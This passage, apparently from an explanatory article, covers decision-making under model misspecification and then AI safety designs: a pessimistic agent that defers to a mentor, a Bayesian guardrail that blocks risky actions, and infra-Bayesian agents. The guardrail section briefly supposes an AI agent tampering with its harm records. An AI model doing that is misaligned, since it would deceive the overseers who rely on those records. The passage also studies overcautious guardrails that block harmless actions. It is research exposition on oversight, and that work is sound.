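A fixed λ represents the same doubt whether the models have predicted well or badly. Lanzani (2025), in *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification*, makes the doubt depend on the record. The agent updates its weights by Bayes' rule and averages R(a, M) over the models, but after n observations it sets

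$$\lambda = \frac{c}{\text{misfit}}, \qquad \text{misfit} = \frac{1}{n}\ln\frac{\text{highest likelihood under any distribution}}{\text{highest likelihood under a listed model}}$$

where c is a positive constant. If the outcomes do not depend on the action, the misfit approaches the KL divergence between the truth and the best-fitting model.

In Lanzani's simplest example, a gambler can bet on heads, bet on tails or stay out. A correct bet pays 1, a wrong one loses 1, and staying out pays 0. Her two models give heads a probability of 0.9 and 0.4, and the true probability is 0.6. The 0.4 model fits better, so if she averages over the models, she eventually bets on tails every time. She expects to win 0.2 a round but loses 0.2 on average, so she would do better to stay out.

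The misfit approaches 0.081. Under the 0.4 model, a bet on tails has positive value only if c is above 0.2, so with c = 0.1 the gambler doesn't bet. If the coin's true chance of heads were 0.41, the misfit would be about 0.0002 and she would correctly keep betting on tails.

Lanzani proves which rule the agent ends up following if its behaviour settles on one action. The rule depends on how the agent's doubt changes relative to the misfit.

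| Case | Rule the agent ends up following | What the gambler does |
|---|---|---|
| A model is exactly right about the action taken, and doubt vanishes when the misfit does | averaging (self-confirming equilibrium) | bets on tails and wins 0.2, if the true chance of heads is 0.4 |
| All models are wrong, and doubt shrinks relative to the misfit | averaging over the best-fitting models (Berk–Nash equilibrium) | bets on tails and loses 0.2 |
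| All models are wrong, and doubt stays proportional to the misfit | penalised rule around the best-fitting models | stays out, if c is below 0.2 |
| All models are wrong, and doubt grows relative to the misfit | maxmin over every distribution the models don't rule out | stays out |

An agent in the last row treats small failures the way a statistician would treat persistent ones. For example, it might divide the total misfit by the square root of n instead of by n.

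Lanzani argues for proportional doubt because it can satisfy two conditions. The agent's long-run average payoff is never much below what it could have guaranteed, and if a model is nearly right, that payoff is close to the best attainable. Averaging fails the first condition, as the gambler's example shows, and permanent maxmin fails the second. The proof assumes that a single model fits best whatever the agent does, which excludes problems like the two slot machines. The right c also varies from problem to problem. Doubt protects the gambler from her models but doesn't give her a better one, so she stays out and gets 0, although a bet on heads would have won her 0.2 a round.

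Proportional doubt also helps with the insurance problem, in which the agent became certain of a model that made disasters 20 times too rare. That model's misfit is 0.041. With c = 1, going uninsured is worth about −1.4 under proportional doubt. Insurance costs 1, so the agent insures.

But misfit raises doubt even when it is irrelevant to the decision. Suppose that model is the agent's only one and is right about disasters, which have a probability of 0.001. It is wrong only about the ordinary outcomes, the first of which happens 70% of the time instead of the roughly 50% it predicts. The misfit is 0.083, and with c = 1 the agent gives up 1 a round to avoid an expected loss of 0.1.

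Behaviour may never settle. Lanzani describes a central bank that can follow a cautious or an aggressive monetary policy. The aggressive policy makes inflation more variable, an effect the bank's models leave out. While the bank is cautious, its models predict well, and its doubt fades until it is willing to try the aggressive policy. The models then predict badly, the doubt returns, and the bank goes back to caution. If c is small enough, neither policy can last.

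Doubt may offset the effects of a mistaken belief or make them worse. The taxpayer who works too much because she misjudges her tax rate will work less if she notices that her tax bills don't fit her model, since earning more exposes her to a schedule she doesn't understand. Lanzani cites a study by Alex Rees-Jones and Dmitry Taubinsky in which around 40% of people had beliefs that fitted a simplified tax schedule but 20% fewer acted on them. This fits the theory, but other reasons for not fully acting on a belief would produce the same pattern. Doubt gives the buyer whose low offers bring her only poor goods another reason to bid nothing, since no other bid has a certain result.

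### Games between players who doubt their own conjectures

In a self-confirming equilibrium, each player chooses the best action given her beliefs, and nothing she sees contradicts those beliefs. Formenti extends the idea to players who fear that all their conjectures about the others are wrong. These players play the same game repeatedly against strangers from a large population and may see only part of what the others did. In equilibrium, each player chooses the best action under a rule of the kind Maselli describes, applied to conjectures that fit what she has seen.

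Some ordinary Nash equilibria then disappear. Suppose a player sometimes stays out, for a payoff of 0, and sometimes makes a bet that wins or loses 1 with equal probability. An expected-utility maximiser is indifferent between the two. A player with λ = 1 still doubts the true frequencies after observing everything, so she values the bet at −0.43 and never makes it.

More informative feedback shrinks the set of equilibria, as in the ordinary theory, but more aversion to uncertainty does not necessarily enlarge it. Pierpaolo Battigalli and colleagues showed in 2015 that ambiguity aversion does enlarge the set when players see their own payoffs. A player has learned the odds of her usual action but not those of the alternatives, so the more she dislikes ambiguity, the less willing she is to switch. A player who fears misspecification may doubt the odds of her usual action too, and more fear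 may lead her to abandon it. Formenti recovers the earlier result by assuming that players see their payoffs and that their fears stay consistent with what they have observed.

### Changing one's mind and refusing information

Ellsberg's urn also shows how ambiguity-averse agents can abandon their plans. Suppose a woman who follows maxmin chooses black-or-yellow over red-or-yellow, because it wins with probability two thirds whatever the urn contains. She then learns that the ball drawn isn't yellow, so her choice is now between black and red. If she updates every distribution in her set, red has a probability between one third and one, and black has a probability between zero and two thirds. She therefore prefers red and will pay to switch.

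She had no such wish beforehand, and both bets would have won if the ball had been yellow. The averaging rule never produces such a reversal.

Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein raised a related objection in 2009, that an agent like this may refuse free information. If the woman expects to hear whether the ball is yellow before she chooses, she knows that she will pick red whenever it isn't, so her bet amounts to red-or-yellow, which wins with probability one third at worst. Without the news, she can be sure of two thirds. She would give up almost a third of the prize to avoid hearing it. The reservoir operator, who averages over her models, never loses by receiving a free rain report, since she can ignore it.

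One reply is that the agent should commit to its plan. If the woman can bind herself to black-or-yellow, the news does her no harm. This works only for agents that can commit, and it requires her to keep a bet that she would reject if she applied her rule again after the news.

Another reply is to change the set of distributions. Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider showed that maxmin agents keep to their plans if the set allows every combination of beliefs about what they will learn and beliefs about what follows. For the urn, the set must combine every possible share of yellow balls with every possible chance of red among the rest. It then includes a distribution in which every ball is red. Black-or-yellow would be certain to lose under that distribution, so the woman prefers red-or-yellow from the start and never changes her mind. But she has to disregard the fact that exactly 30 balls are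 red, and she no longer makes the choices that the rule was meant to explain.

Penalised rules face a similar difficulty. Hansen and Sargent show that an agent who fears errors in a single known model can plan one step at a time and reach the same decisions as an agent who commits to a plan at the start. Once the agent also doubts which model is right, the decisions generally differ. Hansen and Sargent offer a step-by-step rule for that case, but it represents different preferences from those of the agent who commits.

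### Choosing the set or the penalty

The operator releases at t = 10 and holds at t = 100, so the choice of t determines the action. Hansen and Sargent acknowledge that the axioms do not say how to measure the penalty for changing the weights. They compare this with ordinary expected utility, whose axioms leave the shape of the utility function open. Averagers also have to make an arbitrary choice of prior, but the cautious agent often has to choose both a prior and a penalty.

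Hansen and Sargent recommend inspecting the weights the rule produces. At t = 10, the operator evaluates holding as though the wet model had a weight of 0.79. If her evidence could not reasonably support that figure, she should raise t. The adjusted weights are not her beliefs, though, and they change with the action and the stakes.

Lanzani notes that economists have also used the data to choose a fixed penalty, by checking how easily a statistical test could tell the feared distribution from the original model. With λ = 50 and no wet model, the operator feared a flood probability of 0.28 instead of the middling model's 0.05. Over 20 comparable nights of holding, that would mean between five and six floods instead of one. If she has records of 20 such nights with one flood, her penalty is too low. At λ = 100, she fears a probability of about 0.13, or two to three floods, which is much harder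 to rule out.

The smooth ambiguity model needs no set, and Bayes' rule updates its weights, but *A unified decision model for Bayesian ambiguity and non-affine statistics* argues that this depends on using expected utility within each model. Bank regulators instead use expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst few per cent of cases. Suppose a bank gives equal weight to two models. Under one it loses 100 with probability 0.1, and under the other it never loses. The shortfall over the worst 5% of cases is 100 under the first model and 0 under the second, so the average is 50. Under the mixture the chance of a loss is 0.05, so the worst 5% of cases are all losses and the shortfall is 100. A bank that averaged the models' shortfalls could therefore halve its capital requirement by claiming to be unsure which model was right.

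The paper's alternative is to build a set of distributions from the posterior and judge each action by its worst expected utility over that set. In a simple version, the set contains every distribution that gives each model at most k times its posterior weight. With k = 1.25, holding the water is worth −9.75 at worst, so the operator holds it. With k = 1.5, holding is worth −11.5 at worst, so she releases it. Someone still has to choose k, but the evidence determines the rest, and the set shrinks as the posterior concentrates.

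That shrinking is a weakness if every model is wrong, because the posterior then concentrates on a false model and the caution disappears as the set shrinks. The paper treats misspecification separately, with another adjustment based on KL divergence.

### Too much caution

Hansen and Sargent warn that attending only to bad outcomes can produce extreme policies that do poorly in normal conditions. On a dry river, an operator who always releases loses 10 a night instead of 1. Under maxmin over the three models, she would always release even if the wet model had a weight of one in a million. She could drop models below some weight, but then a tiny change in the evidence could remove the wet model and reverse her decision.

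A penalised rule limits the influence of improbable models only while the losses are moderate compared with t. Suppose a stranger threatens the operator with a loss of 1,000 unless she pays 1, and she gives the threat a probability of one in a million. The expected loss from refusing is 0.001, so if she averages over the models, she refuses. Under the penalised rule with t = 10, refusing is worth about −862 and paying is worth −1, so she pays. With t = 100, refusing is worth about −2.2, so she still pays.

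The same rule limits the effect of promises. Pascal's mugger offered an enormous reward with a probability of 10⁻¹⁶. With t = 10, a reward of that probability can raise the value of paying by at most about 10⁻¹⁵, however large the reward is. Pascal therefore keeps his wallet when the mugger promises a reward, though he would hand it over if threatened instead.

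## How do cautious learning agents compare with averaging agents?

For a single decision, the reservoir operator could choose a penalty or a range of weights and check that the choice seemed reasonable. An agent that keeps learning has a harder task, because it must decide which dangers to keep guarding against as evidence comes in while still trying enough things to do well. Researchers have worked out three designs in some detail. In the first, the agent plans for the worst of its most probable models and sometimes hands control to a mentor. In the second, a separate guardrail blocks any action that would be too dangerous under some plausible model. In the third, infra-Bayesianism, the agent averages over hypotheses that each describe only part of the world and assumes the worst about whatever they leave unspecified.

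### A pessimist with a mentor

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an agent whose model class can be as large as AIXI's. The agent keeps one set of weights over models of the world and another over models of its mentor, which may be a person or a policy known to be safe. It updates the world-model weights by Bayes' rule after every step, and the mentor-model weights only after steps in which the mentor acted.

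To choose an action, the agent ranks the world-models by posterior weight and keeps the most probable ones until their total weight exceeds a number β, such as 0.95. It then follows the policy with the best worst case among the models it has kept:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \min_{M \in \text{top models}} V(\pi, M)$$

where V(π, M) is the discounted future reward that policy π can expect under model M.

Suppose the reservoir operator applies this rule without a mentor, with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and a flood cost of 100. If β is 0.7, she keeps only the dry and middling models. Holding is then worth −5 at worst, so she holds. If β is 0.9, she also keeps the wet model, which lowers the worst case for holding to −30, so she releases. Unlike plain maxmin, the rule lets her drop a wet model with a negligible weight.

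An agent that always plans for the worst case rarely tries anything new, so the mentor does the exploring. At each step the agent draws one world-model and one mentor-model from its posterior and calculates the reward the modeled mentor would get in that world. If this exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random positive margin, the real mentor acts instead. The mentor also acts whenever the agent's worst-case value is zero, the lowest possible value.

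Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least about as well as the mentor would from the same position, and that the probability of calling the mentor goes to zero. The agent's retained models come to predict accurately the results of any policy it follows often enough. If the mentor's policy kept looking much better than its own, the agent would keep calling the mentor and would learn what that policy achieves. The agent can also do better than the mentor. In one example, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between actions with rewards of 1 and 0.5. In the long run, the agent takes the better action more than half the time.

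### Avoiding what has never happened

The safety result is that, for any event that has never happened before, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the first to cause it. The designers don't have to describe the event or even think of it.

The proof puts to good use the punishing worlds that made AIXI dogmatic. For an event E, Cohen and Hutter consider a version of the true world in which the reward drops to zero for ever once E happens. Until then, its weight stays at some fixed fraction c of the true model's weight. While the punishing world is among the models the agent keeps, any action that brings about E has a worst-case value of zero. The agent therefore does something else or calls the mentor. If w is the true model's prior weight, the probability that the agent ever causes E for the first time is at most

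$$\frac{1-\beta}{c\,w}$$

This limit can require extreme pessimism. If w is 0.01 and c is 0.001, a β of 0.95 gives a limit of 5,000, which rules nothing out. Lowering the limit to 0.1 requires a β of 0.999999. Cohen and Hutter suggest first leaving the mentor in charge for a long time, so that the true model starts with much more weight. With w close to 1, a β of 0.9999 gives the same limit of 0.1. The protection also depends on how simple the event is. Under a prior that halves a model's weight for each extra bit, protecting against an event that takes ten more bits to describe requires 1 − β to be about a thousand times smaller.

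The theorem covers good events as well as bad ones. An agent this pessimistic would probably never burst the dam, but it would also probably never try a better release schedule before the mentor did.

These results assume that the class contains the true world and its punishing versions, that the list of mentor-models contains the mentor's policy, and that true rewards always stay above some positive minimum. The performance results hold only in the limit and give no rate of convergence, and the agent is practical only for very simple classes. The agent may also never find the best policy. Cohen and Hutter accept this because asymptotic optimality, the stronger guarantee that Thompson sampling can meet, is incompatible with safe behaviour in general environments.

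### Blocking actions that might do harm

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) leaves the agent unchanged and adds a guardrail. The guardrail stores a posterior over theories, which are world-models that also give the probability that a proposed action will do harm. It updates the posterior by Bayes' rule and blocks any action whose estimated probability of harm exceeds a threshold.

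An averaging guardrail would use the harm probability averaged over the theories, which can be too low if the true theory has little weight and predicts more harm than the others. Bengio and colleagues therefore look for an upper limit on the harm probability under the true theory, without knowing which theory that is.

When the observations are independent draws, the guardrail can multiply each theory's posterior weight by its harm probability and pick the theory with the highest product. After enough data, the harm probability under that theory is at least as high as under the true one. The theorem doesn't provide a way to determine when there is enough data.

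An agent's actions change what it sees, so its observations are usually not independent draws. For this case, Bengio and colleagues use a fact about Bayes' rule. Let w be the true theory's prior weight. One divided by its posterior weight starts at 1/w and never rises on average, so the chance that it ever reaches 1/(δw) is at most δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, then, the true theory's posterior weight never falls below δw. The product of its weight and its harm probability also can't exceed the largest such product in the class, which gives

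$$P(\text{harm} \mid \text{truth}) \;\le\; \max_M \frac{P(M \mid \text{data})\, P(\text{harm} \mid M)}{\delta\, w}$$

Suppose the true theory has a prior of 0.01 and the designers accept a failure probability δ of 0.1. The divisor is then 0.001. Any theory that has a posterior weight of 0.001 and predicts certain harm raises the limit to 1, which excludes nothing because a probability can't exceed 1. A well-supported theory can raise the limit further even if it predicts a low probability of harm. For example, a theory with a weight of 0.95 and a harm probability of 0.01 gives a limit of 9.5.

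A tighter version avoids the division. The guardrail ranks the theories from most to least probable and keeps each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of that theory and all those ranked above it. If α is less than δw, then with probability at least 1 − δ the kept theories always include the true one, so the highest harm probability among them is an upper limit on the true harm probability.

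The table compares the methods for a single action. The probability of harm is 0.01 under the leading theory, 0.05 under a second theory, and 1 under a third, alarming theory. The leading theory has a weight of 0.95, and the second has whatever weight the other two leave. The prior and δ are as before, and α is just below 0.001.

| Weight on the alarming theory | Average harm probability | Limit with division | Limit over the kept theories |
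|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.013 | 9.5 | 1 |
| 0.0005 | 0.012 | 9.5 | 0.05 |

Even with the tighter limit, a single alarming theory can determine the result, and halving that theory's weight changes the limit from 1 to 0.05. Bengio and colleagues list excessive caution first among their open problems, because some simple theories may fit any amount of data and still predict harm from harmless actions. A punishing world is one such theory, because the guardrail blocks the only action that could refute it.

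The same persistence can be useful when records of harm might become wrong. Suppose one theory predicts actual harm and another predicts only what the records will show. The two fit equally well while the records are accurate, so a guardrail with a small enough α probably keeps both. If the theory about actual harm counts tampering with the records as harm, the guardrail can block the first attempt at tampering, before the records have ever been wrong.

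### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested their guardrails on a simulated bandit with ten arms. Each arm has ten features that are either on or off, and a hidden list determines which features add to the arm's average reward. If any reward exceeds a threshold, the bandit explodes and the episode ends, so the most rewarding arms are also the most dangerous. They ran 10,000 episodes of up to 25 steps.

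The tighter guardrail rarely blocked anything when α was close to 1, and explosions were frequent. When α was close to 0, it blocked nearly everything, so the agent was safe but earned little reward. At intermediate values, it performed much like the averaging guardrail, sometimes with more explosions and less reward, and sometimes with fewer explosions and more reward. At high values of α, it usually underestimated the danger of arms whose true chance of exploding was one half.

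The 1,024 possible hidden lists are equally likely a priori. The theorem therefore gives a guarantee only at the very cautious end of the range. It gives 90% confidence only if α is below about 0.0001, and it gives no confidence once α is above about 0.001.

The test also favoured averaging, because the researchers drew the hidden list from the same distribution that the guardrails used as their prior. It doesn't show how the guardrails would compare under a bad prior, where one would expect caution to help most. A low threshold per action also isn't enough for safety over many actions. Even a guardrail given the true theory allowed many explosions when its threshold was 0.1. If every action had a 10% risk, the chance of an explosion within 25 steps would be 93%.

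### Hypotheses about part of the world

A Bayesian model has to give a probability to everything the agent might see. Vanessa Kosoy, who developed infra-Bayesianism with Alexander Appel, explains on the podcast AXRP that this is a problem because an agent can only use models simple enough for it to compute. A Bayesian agent is therefore in effect certain that the world is that simple.

Kosoy's example is an infinite string of bits. One hypothesis might be that every second bit is zero, with no prediction about the bits in between. It corresponds to the credal set of all distributions with that property, including uncomputable ones. The agent gives prior weights to many such sets. If the true process belongs to one of them, the agent can learn this and use it.

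To evaluate an action a, the agent takes the worst case within each hypothesis h and averages over the hypotheses by weight:

$$\sum_h w_h \, \min_{p \in h} \mathbb{E}_p[\text{utility of } a]$$

Suppose the reservoir operator has two hypotheses about the chance of a flood if she holds. Under the first, which has a weight of 0.9, the chance is between 0.01 and 0.05. Under the second, which has a weight of 0.1, it is between 0.05 and 0.30. She takes the worst case within each range and averages the two by weight, so holding is worth 0.9 × (−5) + 0.1 × (−30) = −7.5, and she holds. If she took the worst case over both ranges together, holding would be worth −30 and she would release. If each hypothesis gave a single probability instead of a range, she would be an ordinary averager.

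The formula also gives a definite answer for the catch-all, which the operator can represent as the set of all distributions. If the worst imaginable outcome could follow any action, then after she scales down her other weights, the catch-all lowers the value of every action by the same amount and doesn't affect her choice. She no longer has to invent a flood probability for dangers she hasn't thought of, but the catch-all doesn't protect her from them. For example, a 5% weight on "anything could happen" won't stop her from holding the water while a landslide blocks the river upstream.

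### Remembering what didn't happen

The woman who bet on black-or-yellow in Ellsberg's urn wanted to switch to red once she heard that the ball wasn't yellow. Infra-Bayesian updating prevents such reversals by still counting the value of outcomes that the evidence has ruled out.

For each distribution in the set, the agent keeps the probabilities of whatever is still possible, without scaling them up to add to one. It also keeps a number for the value that the ruled-out outcomes would have contributed. Suppose a fraction q of the balls is black, where q may be anything from 0 to 2/3. The fraction of yellow balls is then 2/3 − q. Both of the woman's bets would have paid 100 on yellow, so the carried value is 100 × (2/3 − q). After she hears that the ball isn't yellow, betting on black is worth

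$$100\,q + 100\left(\tfrac{2}{3} - q\right) = 66.7$$

whatever q is. Betting on red is worth 33.3 plus the carried value, which could be zero.

| Method, after the news | Black, worst case | Red, worst case | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule on each distribution | 0 | 33.3 | red |
| Infra-Bayesian updating | 66.7 | 33.3 | black |

She keeps to her plan and has no reason to avoid the news. The full method also rescales the set after each update, but this doesn't change the ranking of the actions.

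The carried value, unlike a Bayesian's posterior, depends on the agent's utilities and on what it would have done if it had seen something else. Two agents with the same starting beliefs and evidence but different goals will therefore store different things.

In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built a small working agent of this kind. A credal set usually contains infinitely many distributions, but their program stores only the set's corners, because the worst case always lies at one of them. When they gave the agent a single hypothesis with no ambiguity, it made the same choices as a Bayesian agent in four two-armed bandits.

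### Regret against a guaranteed value

In *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, Kosoy (2024) studied how fast an agent can learn which partial hypothesis is true. In each round the agent chooses an action, and an adversary then chooses the outcome's distribution from a set attached to that action. The adversary may choose differently every round and respond to everything the agent has done. The agent knows a list of hypotheses about these sets but not which one is true.

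Let V be the highest expected reward per round that an agent could guarantee if it knew the true hypothesis. The regret over T rounds is

$$T\,V - \mathbb{E}[\text{total reward}]$$

This standard is weaker than the usual one, as the seller who could charge 1 or 2 illustrates. Suppose she replaces her two wrong models with one partial hypothesis, that the probability of a customer buying is between 0.5 and 0.8 at price 1 and between 0.2 and 0.4 at price 2. Price 1 then guarantees an average of at least 0.50 per customer and price 2 guarantees at least 0.40, so she always charges 1. The true probabilities of 0.55 and 0.25 lie inside her ranges, and she earns an average of 0.55 instead of the 0.511 she earned before.

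If the true probability of a sale at price 2 were 0.35, still inside her range, price 2 would earn 0.70 per customer, but she would keep charging 1 and earning 0.55. She would be earning 0.15 less per customer than she could, yet her regret would be negative because 0.55 is more than the guaranteed 0.50. To do better, she needs a more specific hypothesis. If her list also included the hypothesis that at least 30% of customers buy at price 2, that hypothesis would guarantee 0.60 from charging 2. A learner with low regret on every hypothesis would then have to average nearly 0.60 or more in the long run, which it could do only by charging 2.

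For problems with linear constraints, Kosoy proved that regret grows at most roughly as the square root of the number of rounds, T. The limit on average regret per round therefore falls by a factor of about ten when the number of rounds rises a hundredfold. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, tightened the limit, making it proportional to the dimension of the hypothesis class rather than to the dimension squared. They also proved a square-root limit for agents that act over many episodes in a world with finitely many states, where the best earlier limit grew as T to the power 2/3.

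The estimation method works like a betting market. Each hypothesis is a bettor with some wealth, and it bets against the market's forecast whenever the forecast falls outside its set. An extra bettor profits if the forecast reward is higher than the reward the agent gets. The algorithm sets each forecast so that the bettors' total wealth can't grow. No bettor can then keep winning, so the forecasts can't stay far outside the true set or too optimistic for long.

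These algorithms take too much computation to be practical. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) describes a special case in which a program can achieve square-root regret in a reasonable time. In this case, the actions and the outcomes each fill a ball, the reward is linear, and each hypothesis puts linear constraints on the average outcome. Several small generalisations are NP-hard, so they probably have no fast algorithm.

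They also describe a simpler learner whose regret grows as T^(2/3). It keeps a deliberately narrow guess about which average outcomes each action can produce, and it first tries any action for which it has no guess. It then picks the action with the best worst case, repeats it for a long block of rounds, and widens the guess if the average result falls outside it. A narrow guess makes the worst case look better than it is, so the learner tries actions that a thorough pessimist would avoid. It is optimistic about which hypothesis is true and pessimistic only within each one. Kosoy's original algorithm is optimistic in the same way. Cohen and Hutter's agent is pessimistic in both respects and needs a mentor to explore for it.

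### A test with a trap

Aryal and colleagues compared their infra-Bayesian agent with Bayesian ones on a two-armed bandit. One arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In a risky world, the arm with the higher probability of reward sometimes causes a loss of 1,000. In a safe world, there are no such losses. The infra-Bayesian agent averages over which arm is better but takes the worst case over whether the world is safe or risky. The greedy Bayesian agent averages over both.

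| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Bayesian prior on "risky" | Median regret | Runs with a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | infra-Bayesian | none | 9.6 | 4% |
| 0.99 | greedy Bayesian | 0.99 | 9.6 | 4% |
| 0.99 | greedy Bayesian | 0.01 | 609.6 | 65% |
| 0.01 | infra-Bayesian | none | 39.6 | 0% |
| 0.01 | greedy Bayesian | 0.01 | 0.4 | 1.5% |

Thompson sampling did slightly better than the greedy rule when the prior was wrong (median 595.2) and worse when the prior was right (median 28.8).

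The figures fit runs of 100 rounds and a 1% chance of catastrophe per pull. A pull of the trapped arm would then yield 9.6 less reward on average than a pull of the other arm, so a regret of 9.6 corresponds to a single pull. The Bayesian with the wrong prior pulled it about 63 times in a typical run, presumably until the first catastrophe proved that the world was risky. In safe worlds, a pull of the worse arm yields 0.4 less than a pull of the better one, so the infra-Bayesian agent pulled the worse arm 99 times out of 100. It never found out that the world was safe, because the worse arm behaves the same way in both kinds of world.

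With the same figures, an averager that knows which arm has the higher reward expects 0.7 − 10w from that arm and 0.3 from the other, where w is its weight on the risky world, so it avoids the higher-reward arm whenever w is above 0.04. A completely unsure Bayesian, with a weight of one half on the risky world, would therefore have been as cautious as the infra-Bayesian agent and lost as much in safe worlds. Aryal and colleagues tried only weights of 0.99 and 0.01. Their result shows that ignoring a danger leads to large losses when the danger is nearly always real, but any moderately cautious prior would also have avoided those losses.

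Another of their tests has a similar weakness. Each round, an unknown process sets the chance of a reward, between 0.3 and 0.7 for the first arm and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the second. The infra-Bayesian agent always takes the second arm, which guarantees at least a 0.4 chance of a reward. Each Bayesian agent in the comparison was certain of one extreme combination of chances, and some chose the first arm. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior over the ranges would also have chosen the second arm.

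They call the work a proof of concept. The agent handles only small sets of hypotheses, and only problems in which every round offers the same choice. Its regret still grows in proportion to time. The trap is also milder than an irreversible one, because an agent that loses 1,000 can switch arms and continue.

### What the class must still contain

Like an averaging agent, the pessimistic agent and the harm guardrail need their class to contain the exactly true model. They protect better than averaging does when that model is in the class but has a low weight. If the true model is missing, Bengio and colleagues note that with independent observations the best-fitting theories take its place, and the harm limit then applies only to what those theories predict. In the insurance problem, the best-fitting model made disasters 20 times too rare, so a guardrail that relied on it could approve an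 action it should block.

For infra-Bayesian agents, Kosoy and Pathak still assume that the class contains a true hypothesis, but that hypothesis only has to describe part of the world correctly. This makes it easier to learn alongside other agents. For example, a dam operator doesn't need a complete model of the operator upstream, which would have to include his model of her. She can use a hypothesis such as "he never releases more than a certain amount in a day", which may be true however he makes his decisions.

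Including the set of all distributions ensures that some set on the list contains the truth. But with that set alone, the agent can guarantee nothing better than the worst possible outcome. Narrower sets allow stronger guarantees but are more likely to exclude the truth. Someone still has to choose them, so worst-case reasoning shifts much of the problem from choosing probabilities to choosing sets. This helps when people know a limit but not the odds within it, as an engineer may know the most water a spillway can carry. It also helps when the list contains many sets and the agent can learn which of them contain the truth.

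Caution doesn't help with a danger that none of the agent's distributions include. In the trap bandit, the researchers told the infra-Bayesian agent that the world might be risky. If they had left that possibility out, every distribution the agent stored would have given a loss of 1,000 zero probability, and the agent would have preferred the higher-reward arm, as the misinformed Bayesian did.
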